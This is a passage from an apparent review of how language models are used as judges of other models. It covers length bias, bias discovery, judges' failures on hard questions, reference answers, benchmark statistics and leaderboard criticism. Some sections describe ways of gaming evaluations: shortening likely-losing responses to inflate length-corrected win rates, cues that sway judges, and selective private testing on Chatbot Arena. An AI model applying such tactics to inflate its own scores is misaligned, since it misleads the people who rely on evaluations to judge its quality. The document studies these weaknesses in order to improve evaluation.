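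Correcting for length creates another problem when a model usually writes much less than the baseline. GPT-4's responses were a little over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, so its corrected score is a prediction about longer responses that it never wrote. That may be a fair estimate of its ability, but users get the short responses. It makes sense to report both the raw and corrected win rates, as *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does for its new training method. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on the correction.

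The correction also creates a new way to cheat. If a developer shortens a model's responses wherever they would probably lose anyway, the regression can attribute those losses to length instead of poor quality and make the corrected win rate too high. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's responses, the win rate was 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. They added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Responses with no relevant content have also scored highly on such tests, so correcting for length doesn't by itself prevent manipulation of a leaderboard.

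Other corrections for length correlated slightly less well with Chatbot Arena. One averaged separately over the instructions where a model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, and its correlation was 0.95. Another divided the win rate by a function of length, and its correlation was 0.96. The regression could also correct for lists or other features with an added term for each.

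In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) propose a more general remedy, which puts a mathematically guaranteed limit on the average effect of any measurable bias. They tested it on formatting and other biases with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, and the adjusted results correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99. But users have to know which biases to measure.

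### Searching for unknown biases

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automate the search. They begin with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer responses, and repeat these steps up to four times:

1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse response in each pair so that it appeals to one of the known biases.
2. The judge compares the responses and explains its verdicts. When it picks the worse one, it has to explain its reasoning in more depth.
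3. The larger model reads these explanations and suggests new biases that could account for the mistakes.
4. The larger model rewrites the worse responses in a separate test set to appeal to each suggested bias. If the judge then makes more mistakes than before, the bias goes on the list.

Lai and colleagues applied this to seven fairly small judges and found between 14 biases (Qwen3-8B) and 48 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) in each. These included overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring responses that repeat a source's exact wording.

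The counts are probably too high. Any increase in mistakes, however small, is enough to confirm a bias, and the test set has only about 600 pairs, so some increases will be due to chance. This matters most for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was wrong 48.6% of the time on the unaltered responses, so it was close to guessing.

Length may also explain more of the effect than Lai and colleagues suggest. Rewriting usually made the responses longer, so they cut the new versions back to roughly the original length and tested two judges again:

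| Judge | Mistakes with original responses | Mistakes after rewriting | Mistakes after rewriting and cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

They correctly conclude that length isn't the whole explanation, because some of the increase remained, but about nine tenths of it disappeared. Cutting a response may also remove the passage that appealed to the judge, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from length itself.

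A harder test set, JudgeBench-Pro, gives better evidence of biases unrelated to length, since its altered responses are only 8.4% longer than the originals. Four of five leading models did no better on it than chance. GPT-4o picked the worse response 74.7% of the time, and only Doubao Seed 1.6 did well, picking it 20.4% of the time. However, Lai and colleagues had kept only pairs that another strong model, Qwen3-32B, judged wrongly whichever response came first. The results show that several models share these weaknesses, but their error rates on ordinary pairs would be much lower.

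### Looking inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of bias in *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They added misleading cues to answers without changing the facts or reasoning, and had seven judges score the answers from 1 to 10.

Slight padding raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by only about 0.16 points on average. Adding a sentence saying that the response had been carefully revised raised them by 0.78. A note that most reviewers had found the response unhelpful lowered them by 1.56, but a note that most had found it helpful also lowered them, by 0.46. All seven judges reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones, though GPT-4.1 was less affected than the smaller models.

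Xu and colleagues then compared the activations of three open models with and without each cue. The differences tended to point in a consistent direction for each kind of cue, so the researchers could test whether that direction affected the score. For three unfavourable cues, they added the direction to the judge's activations while it read an unaltered answer, and the score fell as if the cue had been there. Subtracting the direction while the judge read an altered answer brought the score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

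The activations also helped to predict when a cue would lower Llama-3.1-8B's score. Given one case in which the score fell and one in which it didn't, the method told them apart 82% of the time on three benchmarks it wasn't trained on. A language model that only read the text did so 63% of the time. The method could help warn about individual verdicts, but it requires access to the judge's activations, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models such as GPT-4.1. The questions also came from benchmarks with set answers, and the experiments that changed activations didn't cover padding, so it isn't yet known whether the same method would work for length bias on poems and travel plans.

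## Can a judge spot a wrong answer when no right one is supplied?

A judge can usually spot a wrong answer to a question it could have answered itself. On other questions, it often does little better than guessing. The models of 2026 can answer far more questions than those of 2023, so they catch many mistakes that earlier judges missed, but they still have the same problem with questions that are too hard for them.

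### A sum that makes no sense

One query in the Koala set begins "Mick pays his teacher $800 for 40 lessons worth 2 hours each". The user then asks how much Mick received, if this is all he is going to pay. People don't normally receive money for paying a bill, so the question contains a mistake. A model could answer that Mick pays $20 a lesson or $10 an hour, or that he gets 80 hours of teaching. If the user meant the teacher, the answer is $800.

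Suppose one response divides 800 by 40 and concludes that Mick received $20. Another says the question is unclear and includes a request to confirm whether the user wants the price of a lesson. The second response is more useful, but a judge could easily prefer the first because the division is correct and the response looks complete. To see the problem, the judge has to think about what the $20 represents. Bai and colleagues' reward models had a similar weakness when they scored a fluent but false account of US elections above an admission of ignorance.

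The Koala question about the music shop omits the number of sneakers and also gives a subtotal that doesn't match the prices. The customer spends $25 on two T-shirts at $5 each and five hoodies at $2 each, which should cost $20. If she bought one pair of sneakers, the total could be $133 using the stated $25 or $128 using the correct $20. A judge with no notes on the question would have to find both flaws to tell a careful response from a careless one.

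### How a wrong response misleads the judge

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare LLaMA-13B's and Vicuna-13B's responses to ten mathematics questions with definite answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, which gave 20 judgments. The researchers counted a failure whenever GPT-4 described an incorrect answer as correct.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compare the two responses | 14 of 20 |
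| Solve the problem, then compare the responses | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the responses with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

With only ten questions, the difference between six failures and three could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the larger fall from 14.

GPT-4 could solve some of these problems by itself. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The two responses gave totals of $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged that response accurate. When asked the same question separately, it gave the correct total, $280.

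The same thing happened with a logic puzzle. The puzzle was whether bananas cost more than both apples and oranges, given that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas. The correct answer is "true", but both responses said "false". GPT-4 agreed with them and chose the one with the clearer explanation, even though it had answered "true" when solving the puzzle on its own.

A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, which for a judge includes the responses. If a response gives a total of $295, the judge is probably more likely to write $295 in its own working. This would also explain why having GPT-4 solve the problem first didn't eliminate the errors. It had already read the responses, and Zheng and colleagues found that its own solution often contained exactly the same mistake as the responses.

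GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers in this experiment, without seeing either response, and the researchers then added them to the judge's prompt. No outside knowledge was involved, so most of the improvement came from having GPT-4 solve each problem before it saw the wrong answers. The method also needs few extra GPT-4 calls, because one reference per question can be reused for every model tested later.

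### When the judge can't answer the question

A reference that the judge writes for itself can only be as good as the judge. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The formula gives

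½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3.

The reference answer was missing a minus sign, so −3 − 3 became 3 − 3. This made the area zero, which led to the conclusion that there was no triangle. A judge that relied on this reference would mark the correct answer wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references by hand. They also worked with experts to write 160 new questions on business and finance, with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses, and had to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers removed the responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, then made 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

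Five of the six models then acted as judges and had to pick the correct response. The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer as the reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
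| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

With two responses to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, so a kappa of k means the judge was right about (50 + 50k)% of the time. Without a reference, GPT-4o therefore picked the correct response about 89% of the time when it could answer the question itself and 65% when it couldn't. Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it couldn't answer.

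An average can hide this. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the 200 questions correctly. If 70% of the pairs had come from those questions, its judgments would have been right 82% of the time overall. But the remaining 30% are the hardest questions for GPT-4o and the most likely to show that a new model is better than it.

Using the judge's own answer as a reference helped only when that answer was right. When it was wrong, four of the five judges scored slightly lower and the fifth scored the same, though most of these drops are within the margin of error. A correct reference helped more than a better judge did. On questions the judge itself couldn't answer, the small Qwen model scored 0.63 with a human-written reference, while GPT-4o scored 0.16 with its own answer as the reference.

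Whether a person wrote the reference doesn't seem to matter much. GPT-4o references that people had verified worked about as well as human-written ones, so a team can save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing references. Deliberately wrong references made the judges reject many correct responses, and could be worse than no reference. A reference from an unrelated question didn't have that effect, presumably because the judges recognized it as irrelevant. Judges occasionally identified a wrong reference and disregarded it, but more often they accepted a wrong response through an error in their own reasoning, such as claiming that the response matched the reference when it didn't.

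The experiment also supports the idea that self-preference comes partly from judges repeating their own mistakes. When judges graded single responses, they accepted their own wrong answers as correct more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was largest when they had no reference or only their own, and a human-written reference reduced it. A judge's own references, even when checked, may be less safe, since Krumdick and colleagues found that a model's own references increased the bias.

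### LLMBar and JudgeBench

A judge that agrees with people can still be wrong, because people can be wrong too. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using pairs in which one response is better for a reason that doesn't depend on taste. In LLMBar, which Soumik used to test remedies for bias, the better response is the one that follows the instruction.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) test whether judges can recognise a correct answer. They argue that a judge should first ask whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then consider style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. The correct answer, "Madrid", should beat both, even if it is badly written.

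They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They collected hard questions with known answers, from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests.
2. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times.
3. They kept the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once.
4. They paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

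This produced 350 pairs, 154 of them about general knowledge. One model wrote both responses in each pair, so they are similar in style, and a judge can't succeed by preferring the more polished writer. The researchers also removed responses that an automatic marker had failed only because of their formatting, since the formatting would have given the judge an easy clue.

The judge evaluates each pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or once with a tie in the other order. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that picked at random each time would score 25%, while one that picked a response at random and kept it in both orders would average 50%.

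GPT-4o and many other strong models of 2024 did only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o's result is partly due to the design, because the benchmark uses questions on which it had contradicted itself. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may be unusually hard for the model that wrote the responses. This can't explain the other models' results, though they may well have struggled with similar questions.

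### Judges in 2026

Two years later, several models can judge most JudgeBench pairs correctly. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 17 datasets, including JudgeBench. Kimi-K3 picked the correct response 93.5% of the time, Qwen 3.6-27B 90.9%, Gemma-4-31B 88.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 71.4%. Only a quarter of each dataset was held out for testing, so these figures probably come from fewer than 100 pairs, and the scoring may be more lenient than the original. Still, the best results are far above guessing. The much larger DeepSeek model did worse than the fairly small Qwen and Gemma models, so size is a poor guide to how well a model judges.

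This is to be expected if judging depends on being able to answer the question. Good models now routinely solve exam questions and competition problems that GPT-4o got wrong in 2024. A current judge should rarely make mistakes like the $295 bookshop bill, especially if it reasons at length before giving its verdict.

Judges disagree about correctness more than about most other qualities. Cao and colleagues asked each judge to pick an overall winner and to compare the responses separately on 87 attributes, such as clarity and harmfulness. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the separate comparisons on average. They agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

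These low figures are partly due to how the researchers selected the cases. Two judges who disagree about which answer is correct will probably choose different winners, so disagreements about correctness should be common among cases with opposite verdicts. The judges also included some very small models. The low figures still mean that when two judges give opposite verdicts, you can't assume they differ only in taste, because one of them may have missed a mistake.

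The best models are harder to evaluate because there may be no better model to judge them. One possible remedy is for people to check a small sample of responses, measure how often the judge is wrong, and correct its average accordingly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of checked answers needed by more than half. A test that would need 1,000 checked answers without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

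An accurate judge may still be of little use. In an extreme case, a judge that approves every response is right 90% of the time if the model answers 90% of questions correctly, but it would also approve every response from a model that got everything wrong. To find the few mistakes a very good model makes, a judge has to make even fewer mistakes than the model does.

### Would an expert agree?

Many requests have no single right answer but still require knowledge. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of dietitians and psychologists on questions in their own fields.

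| Who is compared | Dietitians | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4, told to judge as an expert, and an expert | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and an expert | 64% | 60% |

Ordinary users agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. GPT-4 was apparently judging more like them than like a specialist, and telling it to act as an expert closed only about a third of the gap. The experts also disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, so not every disagreement between an expert and GPT-4 was GPT-4's mistake. But ordinary users are less able than experts to notice bad medical advice, so their agreement with GPT-4 is weak evidence that it would catch a bad answer to a question like that of the Koala user with kidney disease who asks when to start insulin.

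More recent models have had trouble with specialist marking as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. A language model's marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners, who included experienced members of the chamber. This shows that the model couldn't stand in for the examiners, but not that it was wrong each time, because judging legal writing is partly a matter of opinion.

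### The false promise of imitation

Koala's makers soon had reason to doubt the crowdworkers who had rated it favourably against ChatGPT. On 25 May 2023, the seven people who had announced Koala and one new colleague published a much less optimistic paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They asked whether a weaker model can catch up with ChatGPT by training on its responses.

The researchers collected ChatGPT responses that were already public, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 responses from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from chat servers. They trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on different amounts of this material, up to 150 million tokens.

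About 70 crowdworkers then compared the new models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. As with Koala's own test, none of the prompts were about coding.

Tests with answer keys gave different results. The table below shows the models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31. The scores come from the version published in 2024 as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*.

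| Model | Before training | After training on general ChatGPT responses | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The models that had impressed the crowdworkers were no more accurate on factual questions than before imitation training, and seemed to be less accurate. They also did not improve on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics, even with more imitation data. Training on 6,000 factual questions and answers did help with factual questions, so imitation can teach a particular skill if the examples cover it.

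The general training did teach the imitation model ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT included a list in its response, the original LLaMA also included one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

One example question was how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older way to train a system by trial and error. ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an introduction, a numbered list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the imitation model began its list by claiming that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it doesn't use a critic at all. A crowdworker who had never heard of either method would have had trouble choosing between the two answers.

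Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can easily mistake a confident style for a correct answer. This fits with HH-RLHF, where workers let broken links through. GPT-4's verdicts were similar to the crowdworkers', though it chose ChatGPT's answers slightly more often, so replacing people with a model judge wouldn't have exposed the problem.

The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the researchers didn't count the factual errors in the 255 responses that people judged. Many of those prompts may have needed little knowledge, in which case the crowdworkers could have been right that the responses were about equally good. "Equal or better" is also a generous measure, as with Koala. Some of the fall on Natural Questions may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and a model trained to chat may put the right name inside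 a longer sentence. The researchers suspect a conflict between conversational training and the style of the tests. The crowdworkers also detected some differences in ability, since they gave higher ratings to larger models, which did better on the factual tests too.

Results from Zheng and colleagues support the main point, though. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, which raised its MT-bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. With their full set of conversations, about 77 times as much text, the MMLU score was almost ten points higher, at 47.1, but the MT-bench score was still only 6.00.

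### Which requests need a reference?

Whether a judge needs a reference depends mostly on whether a response can be wrong in a way that the judge wouldn't notice. For the kinds of query in the Koala set, a sensible division would be:

| Kind of request | Koala example | What the judge should have |
|---|---|---|
| Something to write or invent | The play about a porcupine | Only the request |
| A supplied text to edit or summarise | The article on Northern Irish slang | The whole text, to check the response against |
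| General advice or ideas | Things to do in Okinawa | Usually only the request, plus a way to check names and dates |
| Specialist advice | When to switch to insulin | An expert's answer, or an expert as the judge |
| A question with one right answer | The bank's use of consumer reports | The right answer |
| A faulty sum or puzzle | What Mick received | A note that explains the flaw |

A strong judge of 2026 could handle most of Koala's one-answer questions without help, since few of them are difficult. Supplying the answers is still worthwhile because it takes so little work. Koala has 23 such questions and eight faulty ones, so someone would have to write 31 short notes, which every later test could reuse.

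It isn't always obvious which of the harder questions the judge can answer. An easy check, based on how Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, is to have the judge answer each question several times without seeing any responses, and set aside the questions on which its answers conflict. This won't reveal mistakes the judge makes every time, so a person should still verify a sample of the consistent answers.

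## Are these questions enough to tell two models apart, and do they resemble real use?

Eighty questions are enough to tell a good chatbot from a bad one, but not to separate two versions of the same model whose win rates differ by a few points. AlpacaEval, with 805 questions, is much better at separating such versions. It is less clear that its questions resemble what people ask chatbots today, because the evidence comes from a small demonstration website in 2023 and from comparisons with Chatbot Arena, which also has problems.

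### How much of a win rate is luck?

A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have included, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. Suppose a model would beat the baseline on a share p of all such questions. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average result is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

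The first term covers the wins, which are 1 − p away from the average, and the second covers the losses. Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In about 95% of tests, the true win rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one. For two evenly matched models, this gives:

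| Question set | Questions | Standard error | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-bench | 80 | 5.6 points | 39.0% to 61.0% |
| Koala | 180 | 3.7 points | 42.7% to 57.3% |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 points | 46.5% to 53.5% |

The median improvement claimed in the published comparisons mentioned earlier is 7.0 points over an even score. A difference of that size would be well within the range of chance on Vicuna-bench, borderline on Koala and clear on AlpacaEval. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, so small differences take many questions to detect. Distinguishing a measured win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 2,400.

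The error is smaller when one model nearly always wins. For GPT-4's win rate of 95.3% on the first version of AlpacaEval, the formula gives an error of 0.7 points, the same figure *AlpacaEval* lists.

### Two models, one set of questions

Leaderboards usually compare each model with the same baseline, so comparing two models means comparing their win rates. If the results of two evenly matched models were independent, the difference between their win rates on 80 questions would have a standard error of 7.9 points, √2 times the standard error of either win rate.

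In practice the two models' results are related, because both will probably beat the baseline where its response is poor. Questions that both models win or both lose don't affect the difference between their scores, so only the others add to the error. If the results differ on d questions out of n and the models are about equally good, the standard error of the difference is roughly (√d)/n. Two models with unrelated results that each win half the time would differ on about 40 of 80 questions, which gives the same standard error of 7.9 points. If they differ on only 20, it falls to 5.6 points.

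*AlpacaEval* used a paired t-test, which compares two models' results question by question, on the 78 possible pairs of 13 models. It found that 150 randomly chosen questions were enough to separate 74 of the pairs, and 50 were enough for most. But the models ranged widely in quality, from text-davinci-001, with a win rate of 15.2%, to GPT-4, with 95.3%. Developers comparing two ways of training the same model will usually find a much smaller gap.

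### What the formula leaves out

The standard error includes the judge's random errors, which add to the variation between questions, but not errors that consistently favour one model. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues had simulated judges and crowdworkers compare GPT-4 with the baseline on the 805 questions. GPT-4's win rate was 79.0% with the simulated judges and 69.8% with the crowdworkers. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the nine-point gap is far too large to be chance.

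The formula also assumes that the questions are a random and independent sample. Vicuna-bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, and a model that does badly on one estimation question will probably do badly on the other nine. If the aim is to predict performance on other kinds of request as well, a correlation of 0.1 between results within a category would make the variance 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. The 80 questions would then be worth only about 42 independent ones. For someone who cares only about these 80 questions, the choice of questions adds no error, and only the variation between repeated runs matters.

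Training also involves randomness, so repeating the same method with a different random starting point produces a slightly different model, perhaps one that is a little worse on everything. Testing one finished model can't show how much of its score is due to the method and how much to luck.

### When nearly every comparison is a win

GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023, which left very little room for a better model to score higher. It lost about 38 of the 805 comparisons, and some of those losses were probably judging errors. This problem, called saturation, has two causes that need different remedies.

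A weak baseline is one reason a test can fail to separate strong models. AlpacaEval 2 uses a stronger baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which brought the win rates of the best models of the time back to near 50%. This fix is temporary, because the baseline dates from late 2023 and a leading model of 2026 should beat it on most questions that the judge decides on merit.

The other cause is easy questions. If two models both give good advice about time management, a stronger opponent doesn't help, because the judge still has to choose between two good responses and may do so on style. *AlpacaEval* warns that its simple instructions probably make the best commercial models look more similar to open ones than they are. But it also notes that its leaderboard showed a larger gap between open models and OpenAI's than other leaderboards did.

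Response length also contributed. AlpacaFarm told GPT-4 to keep its responses under 1,000 characters, and it won 79% of the time on nearly the same questions, although the judges differed too.

### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, addressed the problem of easy questions with Arena-Hard-Auto. They started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena and reduced them to 500:

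1. They removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and prompts that weren't in English.
2. A program grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. They dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five.
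5. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

Scoring the prompts cost about $500. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the majority label from three other language models 85.6% of the time on 200 prompts, but this check didn't involve people.

A judge writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's response with one from an early GPT-4, once in each order. Li and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the model's score by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new sample from the existing results, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score, and do this 100 times. The middle 95% of these scores form the model's confidence interval. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap.

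They compared three benchmarks on 20 leading models, which make 190 pairs:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Pairs separated | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 160 | 43 (22.6%) | 0.90 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 805 | 158 (83.2%) | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 166 (87.4%) | 0.93 |

Arena-Hard-Auto separates about four times as many pairs of models as MT-bench, but only eight more pairs than AlpacaEval 2. It uses fewer prompts than AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that each prompt is more informative, although the judging methods also differ. Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is stricter than necessary, because a paired comparison can distinguish models even when their separate intervals overlap.

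A benchmark can separate models confidently and still rank them incorrectly. For example, a judge that always picked the longer response would confidently separate models that write long responses from those that write short ones. Li and colleagues therefore also calculated a Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes. If a benchmark implies a 90% chance that model A is better than model B, the penalty is 0.01 when that is true and 0.81 when it is false. AlpacaEval 2 had a worse score (0.11) than MT-bench (0.09), even though it separated far more pairs, so some of its confident rankings evidently differed from the Arena's. Arena-Hard-Auto scored 0.069.

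The clearest evidence for choosing hard prompts comes from a second experiment, which used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers compared 250 prompts selected by their method with 250 random ones, using the same judge. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs, and the random ones 75.6%. The correlation with the Arena's ranking was 0.92 for the selected prompts and 0.46 for the random ones.

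That second number is strange, because Chatbot Arena's own ranking comes from ordinary people's prompts. The model judge's scores may depend on different things from Arena votes when a request is easy, and both may depend more on the quality of the content when it is hard. With so few models, some of the gap could also be chance.

Hard prompts make a test better at telling models apart but less like real use. Most of the prompts left in Arena-Hard-Auto after filtering are well-defined technical problems, so someone choosing a chatbot to help with letters and holiday plans may learn little from the results.

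### Do the 805 questions match what people asked?

Dubois and colleagues compared their combined set with 200 instructions they had picked from the Alpaca Demo website's records. They scored 11 systems on both sets with the same simulated judges. A straight line fitted to the two sets of win rates accounted for 97% of the variation (r² = 0.97), and the rank correlation was 0.90.

This shows that the public questions could replace the private ones for roughly ranking those systems. The high r² is weaker evidence than it seems because the systems ranged from a LLaMA not trained for chat to GPT-4, and almost any sensible set of questions would put those two far apart. The rank correlation is more informative about systems of similar quality. With 11 systems, a value of 0.90 means that at least one moved by two or more places between the two rankings.

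Using the same judges for both sets of questions also raises the agreement between the win rates. If the judges favour long responses, they will do so on both sets, and the win rates will match partly for that reason. So the comparison tests the choice of questions but not whether the scores are right.

The "real use" in this experiment was also narrow. People were trying out the Alpaca Demo, a free demonstration of a model with seven billion parameters, and many probably did so out of curiosity. Dubois and colleagues describe these real instructions as relatively simple and limited to a single turn. They didn't include long documents or large programming tasks, so the result is little evidence about how people use the agents of 2026.

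### What does agreement with Chatbot Arena prove?

Chatbot Arena seems to offer a better check, since its visitors bring their own questions. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the Arena across 38 models, but Li and colleagues got 0.92 across 20 leading models. Correlations usually fall when the weakest models are left out, because that removes the easy comparisons. The reported correlation between Arena-Hard-Auto and human rankings also varies. It is 98.6% in the summary of Li and colleagues' paper and 93.2% in their comparison of benchmarks.

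A high correlation makes AlpacaEval a cheap way to predict the Arena's ranking. The correlation is evidence of quality only to the extent that the Arena measures quality. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives one reason to doubt that it does, warning that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

The most detailed criticism comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed two million Arena comparisons and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025, and described several problems:

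- **Private testing.** A few companies could test many versions of a model in secret and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.
- **Unequal data.** Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Companies can use such data for training.
- **Silent removal.** The organisers had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing a model can make its rating unreliable, because the rating then depends on old opponents and old prompts.

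Private testing is a problem because of the sampling error described above. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of five points. On average, the highest rating will be about ten points too high. That corresponds to a win rate of 51.4% against an equal opponent, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together. If the versions do differ in quality, the company will also pick the one that best suits Arena voters, whose preferences may differ from those of its other users.

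Eight of the paper's 13 authors were at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that the company's treatment there prompted the study. This is a reason to read their interpretation with some care, though it doesn't change the counts.

The criticism does little to weaken AlpacaEval's figure of 0.98, which dates from March 2024, near the start of the period it covers. It matters more for anyone who validates a new benchmark against a recent Arena ranking. If developers have tuned their models to the Arena, a benchmark could match its ranking closely by rewarding the same tuning.

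### Have the models already seen the questions?

The Vicuna, Koala and AlpacaEval questions have been on the internet since 2023, so later models may well have had them in their training data. The questions have no reference answers to memorise, but AlpacaEval's public files include many models' responses to all 805 questions and the judge's verdicts on them. A model trained on these files could learn which kinds of response win.

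A model that had memorised GPT-4 Turbo's responses word for word would tie every comparison and score 50% on AlpacaEval 2, over three times GPT-4's ordinary win rate. Copying on that scale is unlikely to happen by accident, but a model could still learn the content and layout of winning responses.

Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same website. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the models learned the peculiarities of the test instead of getting better in general. But the two scores alone can't rule out that the models also got better at hard technical questions, which would be a real improvement. The experiment mainly concerns training on similar prompts, and most Vicuna and Koala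 prompts are unlike Arena-Hard's, so the effect may be a different size on those sets.

Vicuna-bench is too small to measure leakage well by testing whether a model does worse on new questions of the same kind. Even with unlimited new questions, the 80 old ones would leave a standard error of 5.6 points, so a model could gain nearly 11 points from leakage without the difference being statistically significant.

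### Still in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these sets to compare ways of training small models. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added a reward for good written reasoning to an existing training method, DAPO, and had GPT-4.1 compare the two methods on the 80 Vicuna questions. The intervals below come from their percentages, with each tie counted as half a win.

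| Model trained | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41 | 7 | 32 | 55.6% | 45% to 66% |
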